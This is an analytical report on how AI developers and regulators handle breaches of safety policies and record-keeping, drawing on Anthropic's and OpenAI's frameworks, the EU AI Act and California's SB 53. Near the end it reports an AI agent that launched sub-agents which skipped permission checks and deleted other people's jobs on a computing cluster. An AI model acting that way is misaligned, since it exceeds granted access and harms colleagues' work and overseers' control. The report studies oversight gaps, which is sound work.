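# Consequences for Non-Compliance and Record-Keeping Duties in AI Governance Frameworks

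## What are consequences and records in an AI governance framework?

An AI governance framework is a set of rules for how an organisation develops, tests and releases AI systems. Companies write some of these rules for themselves, and governments write others. Non-compliance means failing to do what a framework, policy or law requires, whether or not harm follows. Its consequences are the penalties and corrective actions that follow. Record-keeping duties require people to record who did what and when, and to keep the evidence long enough for someone to check it. Both matter most for developers of the most capable systems, which the industry calls frontier models, because outsiders can see little of the testing before a release.

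### A release without a review

According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Any model that reached a capability threshold defined by the two companies had to go to the board before its first release or its deployment in another product. The response lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

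In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had cleared it. Fortune (2023) reported that a user there complained about the chatbot on November 23, 2022. Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary by the Indian outlet Madhyamam of a 2026 magazine investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. One of OpenAI's directors heard about the release informally, and Microsoft denied the story before confirming it. Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI's board did not learn of the release from the company.

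The test seems to have done little damage. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the model itself posed no huge risk. She was worried about the habit, and said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", as TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

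Musk's lawyers made a similar point about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, alleging that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and the lawyers' paid expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was answering a hypothetical, and the allegation is unproven, but his principle doesn't depend on whether it is true. A review exists because nobody knows beforehand whether a model is safe, so skipping it is a breach even if the model later proves safe.

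### The parts of an enforceable rule

The political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), sorted the statements that guide behaviour in a group into rules, norms and shared strategies. *People Don’t Talk in Institutional Statements* (Watkins and Westphal, 2015) explains that a full rule has five components: an actor, a word such as "must" or "must not", an action, the conditions under which it applies, and an "or else". Ostrom's example is a village where nobody may let animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner of the livestock pays a fine. A statement with no "or else" is a norm, such as a notice telling people to clean the microwave after using it. If it also has no "must", it is a shared strategy, such as the habit that whoever placed a phone call rings back when the line drops.

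By this test, the agreement behind the Deployment Safety Board looks like a norm. It had an actor, an obligation, an action and a condition, but no known penalty fixed in advance. A norm doesn't specify what happens when someone ignores it, but it can still affect behavior. Watkins and Westphal interviewed 76 people involved in restoring woodland around Chicago and found that norms were common and had a real influence on how they worked.

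A threat counts as an "or else" only if it meets Ostrom's conditions, which Conway lists in *Norm Typology and the Study of Commons*: the group must have decided on the consequence beforehand, another rule or norm must direct somebody to impose it, and there must be monitoring. *IG Parser* (2025), the manual for a program that encodes rules in this grammar, therefore treats the "or else" as a separate linked statement with its own actor and action. Suppose a company decides that if a team releases a model without review, the head of risk must suspend the team's right to release anything. The company must then decide what happens if the head of risk does nothing. The chain of enforcement has to end somewhere, usually at a board of directors, a regulator or a court.

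Ostrom also specified, in a passage Watkins and Westphal quote, that a true "or else" is a consequence that would not have occurred without the rule and its enforcement. Bad publicity after a chatbot insults a journalist does not qualify, because it would occur whether or not the company had a review procedure, and a company that skipped the review could avoid it by luck.

Put in terms of AI development, an enforceable rule needs six parts. The release in India had some of them.

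| Part | What it covers | The GPT-4 test in India |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Who must do what | Take the model to the Deployment Safety Board |
| Trigger | When the duty applies | The model reaches a capability threshold and someone plans to release it |
| Detection | How anyone learns of a breach | A director of OpenAI heard informally |
| Decision-maker | Who judges the breach and chooses the response | OpenAI's board had power over its own chief executive, none over Microsoft's staff |
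| Consequence | What follows | No penalty fixed in advance has come to light |
| Record | What evidence remains | The public account rests on interviews, internal documents and court testimony |

A vague trigger can make the rest of a policy ineffective. If a policy applies to models with "significant" new abilities, a team that skipped the review can always claim that the abilities were not significant. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also acknowledged that the science of testing models was too young for such observations to catch every risk.

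Crawford and Ostrom's five components include records only as part of monitoring. In a company, records should be a separate component, because months or years can pass between a decision and the question of who made it. For example, Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 may well be accurate, since the board could have reviewed it after the test in India had begun. The breach was starting the test before the review, and only a record of both dates would reveal it.

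### Where a consequence falls

Some consequences fall on individual staff, who may face discipline or lose access to systems, pay or their job. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. Microsoft's test release in India was one of the red flags behind the firing, according to CryptoRank, a news site that paraphrased other outlets' reports of the trial. This is thin evidence for a direct link, and the board publicly cited only a lack of candour at the time. If the account is right, a test run by Microsoft contributed to the brief dismissal of someone at a different company.

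A company can also respond to non-compliance by delaying a model's release or withdrawing the model. This is easy to confuse with the halts that developers promise in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve company policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Developers normally make these halts because a model has become too capable for its safeguards, not because anyone has broken a rule. Withdrawal is a consequence of non-compliance only when a company pulls a model because someone skipped a required step, as Microsoft would have done if it had suspended the Bing test until the board had finished.

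The company itself can also pay a fine, lose a contract or face a public notice of its breach. Consequences do not always fall on the party the rule targets. Delaying a model reduces the company's revenue, while a fine on the company may not affect the manager who skipped the test. In Ostrom's village, the owner pays when animals trample, which makes sense because the owner can put up a fence. For an AI developer, the corresponding question is who could have stopped the release and whether any of the consequences reach that person.

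### Sanctions, repairs, records and disclosure

A sanction penalises a person or organisation for breaking a rule. Corrective action repairs the failure or prevents its return, and it may involve no sanction. After the test in India, the companies could have taken corrective action by running the missing review and changing Bing's release process so that nothing went out without the board's approval. Cutting a manager's bonus would have been a sanction. The two can overlap, since withdrawing a profitable model is a repair that can cost far more than most fines. A workable test is whether the measure would still be taken if everyone agreed that nobody was to blame, in which case it is corrective action.

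Company policies tend to focus on fixing problems. In the passages that METR collected, G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, assigns a governance board to investigate reports of non-compliance, pass serious ones to senior executives and prepare a plan for responding to them. Elon Musk's company xAI says it may carry out a post-mortem after a dangerous event. Neither passage names a penalty. This isn't necessarily a defect, at least for a first mistake. Ostrom allowed for graduated systems in which an initial or accidental violation brings no tangible sanction but repeated violations do. Such a system also requires records, because someone has to keep count of the violations.

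A record is a document or log that an organisation makes and keeps as evidence of what happened. The retention period is how long the organisation must keep it. Disclosure means giving all or part of a record to a regulator, an auditor or the public. The UK government's 2023 list of safety practices groups record-keeping with internal accountability and puts sharing information with outsiders under a separate heading.

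A company may keep complete records without publishing them, or publish a polished summary with few records behind it. In METR's excerpts, Cohere, a Canadian developer, writes about documentation mainly as material published for customers and others, such as descriptions of a model's abilities and limits. At Microsoft, the executives who decide on a release receive a recommendation and documentation of the model's capabilities before and after safeguards. Cohere's documents help customers choose a product, while Microsoft's, if the company keeps them, could later show what the people who approved the release knew.

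Disclosure can also be full or partial. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a company that signs gives the European regulator its unredacted safety framework but can limit what it publishes to a summary. The Code also separates whether a framework is adequate from whether the company adhered to it, two questions that people often conflate in public debate. A compliance review checks adherence, so passing or failing one doesn't show whether the framework is adequate.

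### Four kinds of regime

The same duty to test a model can appear in four kinds of regime, which differ in who writes the duty and who can impose a consequence.

An internal company policy binds employees because their employer can discipline them. Its weakness is that the managers who wrote the policy can usually rewrite or waive it. The Deployment Safety Board was an internal arrangement of this kind, even though it joined two companies, and Microsoft emphasized that it had created the board well before any law or outside commitment called for one.

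A voluntary public commitment is a company's promise to outsiders. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four joined later. A signatory that breaks its promise may be embarrassed or lose customers, but the commitments give nobody the power to fine it.

A law can also enforce a company's own policy. California's Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so a company that breaks its framework may also break the law. The company still largely chooses what its framework contains, so a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it could violate. The remaining option is a law that sets the rules itself and imposes the same duty on every company in its scope. The EU's AI Act comes closest to this among the laws on frontier models.

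Real laws mix these types. SB 53 contains some direct duties, such as providing an anonymous channel for employees' warnings, while the EU's Code lets signatories define their own risk tiers within set requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of voluntary commitments and laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same four elements across them: a safety framework, transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Much of the practical difference between a voluntary commitment and a law therefore lies in the consequences for breaking it.

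### From one framework to binding law

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The British government published a list of voluntary practices in October, ahead of its AI Safety Summit. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies when METR first compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024).

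By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), so most of that growth must have come in the first three months. In late 2025, METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had promised a framework under the Seoul commitments but had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

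The texts also kept changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Anyone alleging a breach has to establish which version applied at the time.

Binding law came more slowly. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a broad bill on frontier models, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, his veto message said that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 shaped SB 53. The Assembly's analysts called the new bill much narrower than SB 1047 and very light-touch, with transparency as its main instrument. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Steptoe described it as the first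 US state law to impose transparency and reporting requirements on large generative AI developers. It said the closest existing legislation was the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025.

Most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries. By July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), an advocacy group's assessment of the leading developers, still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds to trigger consequences, genuinely independent audits to detect non-compliance, or a clear statement of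 who decides.

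## What happens inside an AI company when its own safety policy is broken?

Anthropic addresses breaches of its safety policy in section 4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026. It also has a separate policy on reporting non-compliance and protecting the people who report it. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company revised the reporting policy internally in February 2026 and posted it in March. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026), still lists both as current. The two documents describe in some detail how a complaint is handled, but give much less detail about what happens to anyone once the process ends.

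### From an engineer's suspicion to the board

An engineer at Anthropic might discover that a software setting has switched off the classifiers, the automatic filters that block help with biological weapons, for one group of users. Something very similar happened in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic promises in its scaling policy to maintain such filters, so the engineer would have reason to suspect a breach but might not be sure. Since February 2026, staff have been able to ask informally about a possible violation without filing a report.

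If the engineer does file a report, it usually goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. Anthropic must also offer as an alternative at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The engineer can sign the report or stay anonymous. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, Anthropic uses a tool called NAVEX for anonymous reports. AIWI also thinks that research partners and organisations that evaluate models can use the channel. It cautions that the channel is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because violations of law and misconduct unrelated to the scaling policy fall under other policies, which Anthropic had not published.

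Anthropic then commits to investigate promptly. Section 4 contains no deadline or named investigator, though "receiving and addressing" reports is one of the officer's duties. The officer may therefore have to address reports about their own decisions, since they also approve decisions to develop or deploy models, review major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversee the resources for implementing it, and interpret its wording. In the example, the officer may have approved the release whose filters were off. Only complaints about the officer's "conduct" have a guaranteed route to a board member, and a complaint about a poor decision may not count as one.

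Whoever interprets the policy's wording can decide whether a duty applies. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it "publicly deploys" a significantly more capable model, but the policy does not define public deployment. In spring 2026, outside readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had already triggered an earlier version of this duty by giving selected partner companies access to its model Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it. If an employee had raised the question through the internal channel, the officer who approves deployments would also have had the authority to decide what counts as a deployment.

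If an investigation substantiates a complaint, Anthropic promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It also promises to document every report and its findings, and to update the board each quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. Including those is useful because a board that sees four unsubstantiated complaints about the same platform in a year can ask why there are so many.

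If Anthropic determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and "may" notify the public. For the engineer's report, much would depend on the meaning of "material", which section 4 does not define. Investigators who read the unfiltered conversations and found no misuse could reasonably decide that the risk was not material. The board would then learn of the failure in the next quarterly update, and the public might never learn of it.

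About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the engineer's report reached the right people and that the board received its updates, but it is less clear that the reviewer would examine whether the filters were running. Anthropic does not commit to publishing the review, and no published result has been found. It does ask the outside reviewers of its risk reports to write for the public. Embedded evaluators may turn out to be a stronger check on Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says their access would let them "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments".

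### How much of the policy anyone can break

The reporting process only applies to non-compliance with the scaling policy, so its reach depends on how many firm duties the policy contains, which is fewer than one might expect. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are explicitly "not hard commitments".

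The rules for safeguards are more complicated. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in one of its periodic risk reports, it commits to either keep its practice in line with the description or track and report noteworthy deviations. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. The company can therefore change or even drop a safeguard without breaking the policy, as long as it reports the change afterwards. This is in tension with its promise in the same document to maintain protections against biological and chemical weapons that are at least as robust as its existing ones. An investigator would have to decide which of the two promises applies to what the engineer found.

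The firmest remaining duties are procedural. For example, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. Breaches of such duties are easy to prove, since anyone with the records can check whether a report appeared on time, but it is much harder to establish whether a safeguard was good enough.

Anthropic says it made the change because the overall risk depends on all developers, and the world could become less safe if one company paused while others continued with weaker protections. Even if this argument is right, the change affects enforcement, because a company that promises mainly to report what it does can break its policy mainly by failing to report.

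### What "corrective action" leaves open

Anthropic's reporting policy lists suspension of access and dismissal as penalties for people who break that policy. A manager who retaliated against the engineer could therefore lose their job under a written rule, while the person who switched off the filters faces only "appropriate and proportional corrective action".

This makes some sense, because retaliation is usually deliberate and damages the channel that the rest of the process depends on, while a wrong setting is usually an accident. But the same phrase also covers deliberate breaches. Someone who knowingly launched a model without a required assessment would face no more definite consequence than someone who misread a configuration file.

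The phrase hardly counts as an "or else" by Ostrom's test, because Anthropic has decided in advance to do something fitting, but not what that would be. Corrective action could mean turning the filters back on, retraining a team, withdrawing a model or dismissing somebody. Some of these measures are expensive, and Anthropic has shown that it will accept large costs for safety reasons. In November 2026, it delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). But that delay was a precaution, so it is little evidence of how the company would treat a person who broke a rule.

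Section 4 also does not specify who chooses the corrective action or whether a second breach brings a heavier response than the first. The most serious gap concerns the chief executive, who jointly approves each risk report with the Responsible Scaling Officer and makes with them "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board's members. They need advance approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create much of the risk.

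If the chief executive overrides the policy, an employee could complain to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes these decisions with him, or to another executive, who probably works for him too. Section 4 guarantees that someone on the board will receive complaints about the officer, but it has no such guarantee for complaints about the chief executive. The board would still hear about the complaint within a quarter and could use its ordinary powers to discipline or remove him, though section 4 doesn't specify when it should.

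Altman's quick return to OpenAI after his firing suggests why a board might need penalties milder than dismissal. Investors and staff may resist a dismissal even when there has been a real breach. A board could more plausibly carry out lesser measures agreed in advance, such as withholding a bonus or suspending the chief executive's authority to approve releases.

The main argument for the vague wording is that it lets investigators fit the response to the cause. Staff who expect a fixed punishment may also hide their mistakes, and then the company can't learn from them. This seems right as an argument against automatic penalties for every breach, but it is much weaker against setting a penalty for concealing a breach or going ahead after a warning. A company could promise leniency to people who report their own errors and dismissal to people who hide them, and both promises would encourage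 reporting.

### What Anthropic did about its own failures

Anthropic has twice disclosed failures of its own in enough detail to show how it responds in practice. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, it reviewed its adherence and listed four areas in which it had fallen short:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended.
- It changed the tasks in its tests of model autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could have required.
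- Some tests lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for, a buffer meant to give warning before larger models became dangerous.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk, and it mostly responded by changing its rules. It clarified the evaluation interval and extended it from three months to six. It resolved the ambiguity about the autonomy tests and amended the policy to acknowledge that its methods could not give confident predictions about the safety margin. It also began to track missing test methods systematically. Anthropic did not mention any consequences for staff in the disclosure.

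Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days, then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six. Punishing anyone over three days would have been silly, and the company had a respectable reason for the change, since in its experience the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. It also published shortfalls that outsiders would have had little chance of finding. But if a company loosens a rule after every breach, its compliance record will improve even if its behaviour doesn't. A useful safeguard would be to have someone other than the people who missed the deadline decide whether it was wrong.

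The second disclosure was far more serious. Anthropic first deployed models with filters to block biological weapons content in May 2025. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A marker intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so this traffic was never reviewed.

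After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search every human message from the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. It also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere, and it revised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

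The repair was thorough, and Anthropic chose to publish it. The Next Web's account does not mention a staff report, a finding of non-compliance or any discipline, so it offers no evidence that the formal process played a part. The process could hardly have started earlier in any case, because it begins when somebody notices a problem, and the setting that disabled the filters also hid the traffic from the people who might have noticed.

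Other failures were also discovered indirectly. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key giving them access to models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed without its blocking filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) points to another case, an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. Anthropic found this only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. A confidential reporting line is useful for reporting a colleague who cuts corners, but catching these failures called for logs and routine checks.

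### Changing the rule instead of applying it

A company that controls its own safety policy can revise it instead of penalizing or correcting a breach. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may not learn of a change until that day. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise.

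In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" threat actors to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, according to The Next Web, the company reported that its models might give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would at least have found it harder to argue that its models fell below the threshold.

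Anthropic said the revision better fit the threat it was worried about, which may be true. Thezvi thinks the new wording describes a reasonable primary scenario but worries that it ignores other routes to the same harm. He expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects the same companies to act when a model is plainly dangerous but falls short of the threshold on a technicality. If he is right, the judgement of the people in charge is a better guide to what companies will do than the written rules. He accepts that rules can sometimes be loosened but thinks the bar should be much higher, especially when a pending decision depends on the change.

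### What other developers promise

Unlike Anthropic's process, which starts with a complaint, OpenAI's starts with a scheduled assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework for California's SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework for the EU's Code of Practice. Under its terms, the company assesses the framework at least once every twelve months. If it finds any non-adherence to the EU Code, it will "draft and implement a remediation plan" and update the framework as appropriate.

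OpenAI promises a remediation plan only for the EU Code, not for SB 53 or its own older Preparedness Framework, which sometimes goes further than the law. The company names no penalty for staff in the governance framework and does not say who approves a remediation plan. It commits to ongoing legal and compliance reviews, which could catch a breach between the yearly assessments.

OpenAI has a fuller procedure for safety incidents. Alerts can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. A response team then looks for the root cause and contains the problem, and the company takes longer-term steps to address the cause and may hold a retrospective. But a safety incident is different from a policy breach. If a team released a model without a required review and nothing went wrong, as seems to have happened with GPT-4 in India, probably no one would classify the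 release as an incident.

The table sets these terms beside G42's, from the passages that METR collected.

| Company | Named consequence | Who decides | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Appropriate and proportional corrective action" | Unspecified, though the Responsible Scaling Officer addresses reports | The board every quarter, or promptly if the risk is material; the public if Anthropic chooses |
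| OpenAI | A remediation plan, for non-adherence to the EU Code | Unspecified, though the legal team oversees changes to the framework | Two board-level bodies and the public, if the framework changes materially |
| G42 | A plan for responding to the breach | The governance board | Senior executives, in serious cases |

OpenAI presents material changes in its framework to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes them in a changelog within 30 days. A breach that leads OpenAI to rewrite the framework would therefore leave a public trace. Oddly, if the company instead kept the framework and changed its practice to comply, which is usually the better response, these terms would not require it to tell anyone outside.

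### Dismissal for breaking other rules

AI companies do dismiss people for breaking rules. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of OpenAI's models, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

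The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, but even on OpenAI's account, the rules that led to dismissal concerned information. Most companies would fire someone for a serious breach of confidentiality, and an AI developer that could not control sensitive information would be dangerous. The case shows that OpenAI will investigate individuals and dismiss them when it considers a rule important enough, but it doesn't show what the company would do to a manager who skipped a safety assessment. There is no publicly known case of a developer dismissing someone for failing to carry out a step in its safety framework.

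Confidentiality rules can also make breaches of a safety policy harder to find. Outside evaluators find breaches partly by talking to employees, and employees who are unsure what they may discuss have good reason to say less. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, but this promise may not protect someone who needs confidential details to show that a criticism is true. A clear list of what staff may tell evaluators would let the company enforce its confidentiality rules without punishing people for cooperating.

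### A rule with a default consequence

Governments have written more definite terms for their own use of AI. In memo M-25-21, issued in 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to stop using any high-impact AI system that did not meet a set of minimum practices, unless a documented waiver applied. This is corrective action on the system rather than a sanction, because nobody has to establish who was at fault before the agency switches it off. An agency that depends on the system still has a strong reason to do the required work on time.

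The important difference between the memo and the company policies is what happens if nobody makes a decision. Under Anthropic's policy, a model with a missing safeguard can stay in use until someone investigates and chooses a remedy. Under the memo, the system must stop unless an official produces a waiver. The waiver is a record of the exception, which an inspector can later compare with what happened.

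A developer could adopt the same default and take a model offline whenever a required assessment was missing, unless the board signed a waiver with reasons and an expiry date. This would cost a developer much more than it would cost most agencies, since a frontier model may bring in a large share of the company's revenue, so the board would face more pressure to grant waivers. But the board would have to approve each exception explicitly, and the chief executive could not keep the model running by leaving the question undecided.

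## What records must an AI developer keep?

The waiver in the US government memo is one kind of record. An AI developer may also have to describe its system, log how it operates, assess its risks, explain the decision to release it and document any incident that follows. No single instrument covers all of these. The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice set the most detailed duties, and California's SB 53 and the companies' own frameworks add others. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it conforms.

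| Subject of the record | Main duties | Who can see it | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Model documentation (EU Code); technical documentation for high-risk systems (AI Act) | EU or national authorities | Ten years |
| Its operation | Automatic logs for high-risk systems (AI Act) | The developer, and authorities on request | Six months |
| Risk assessment | Risk Report (Anthropic); Model Report (EU Code); transparency report (SB 53) | The public, with redactions; the EU's AI Office in full | Ten years for descriptions of tests and safeguards (EU Code); five years for redacted text (SB 53); none stated by Anthropic |
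| Decision to release | Written justification and tracking of key decisions (EU Code) | The AI Office | None stated |
| Exceptions and breaches | Reasons for certain departures (EU Code); findings on non-compliance (Anthropic, ISO/IEC 42001) | The AI Office, Anthropic's board or a certifying auditor | None stated |
| Incidents | Incident reports (EU Code, SB 53) | The AI Office and national authorities; California's Office of Emergency Services | Five years (EU Code) |

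Descriptions of the system have the longest retention periods. There is no retention period for records of release decisions or exceptions, which someone investigating a suspected breach would probably want to see first.

### The system and its operation

Developers who sign the Code's Transparency chapter complete a Model Documentation Form for each general-purpose model. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, the form covers the model's architecture, size, licensing, intended uses and training. Signatories must keep it up to date and retain earlier versions for at least ten years after the model's release. ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains that the underlying legal duties apply to nearly all providers of general-purpose models. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which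 artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. For these models, signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for ten years.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their use, such as screening job applicants. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists the records a provider must keep available to national authorities for ten years, including the technical documentation, the papers on its quality management system and any decisions by outside certifiers.

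The EU has postponed these rules by amending the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The ten-year duty will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. The general-purpose duties had already begun in August 2025, so a frontier developer gets more time only if it also sells a high-risk system.

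High-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people notice when a system has become risky or changed substantially, according to Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024). Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise.

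Keeping records for only six months can be too short. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons content were off for its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. If the company had kept only six months of conversations, it would have had no evidence about roughly the first five months of that period. The Next Web reported that Anthropic could search the whole period only because it still had the raw transcripts.

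Developers have reason to delete conversations sooner, because conversations contain personal information and a large archive is a target for thieves. But a developer could delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep a much smaller log of which safeguards ran on which traffic. This log would contain little about any user, and a routine check of it would have revealed Anthropic's gap.

Developers also need logs of what happens inside the company, particularly as AI agents do more of the work. Anthropic plans to "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs" of all critical AI development, and to have AI search them for problems. It had not yet achieved this in August 2026. Thezvi describes a case from that month's Risk Report in which an employee whose AI use was unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped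 permission checks. Anthropic noticed only after the agent had deleted other people's jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident.

### Two kinds of risk assessment

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must describe the threats it considered, its tests of each model, and its safeguards and how well they work. It must also judge the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, as well as any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than their predecessors through misalignment or by automating research. The information can be up to 30 days old when the report is published.

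In these reports, Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what the previous report described, along with any safety roadmap goals it missed. If it started using a powerful model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

The EU's Model Report covers one model or a group of models. Under the Code text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer must give the report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. It includes all test results relevant to systemic risk, how the developer scored them, how it drew out the model's abilities and what access it gave its testers. For its most capable models, the developer must normally send an update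 every six months. Each update has a version number, a date and a list of changes.

OpenAI uses its Safety and Security Model Report to meet both this duty and California's demand for a transparency report, but its public terms for the six-monthly update are looser than the Code's. The Code lets a developer skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances", such as its access to tools, have not changed. OpenAI's terms let it skip one if the capabilities have not "materially" changed. Giving a model new tools without retraining it could therefore require an update under the Code's wording but not under OpenAI's, although OpenAI separately lists riskier integration into its systems as a ground for an update. OpenAI's public framework is a summary, and the full text may be stricter.

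Anthropic's Risk Report is better for finding weaknesses that affect many models at once, while the Model Report is better for checking a particular release. If a model is released just after a Risk Report, the next report could be almost six months away. Anthropic covers much of this gap by publishing a system card with each release and a separate risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable.

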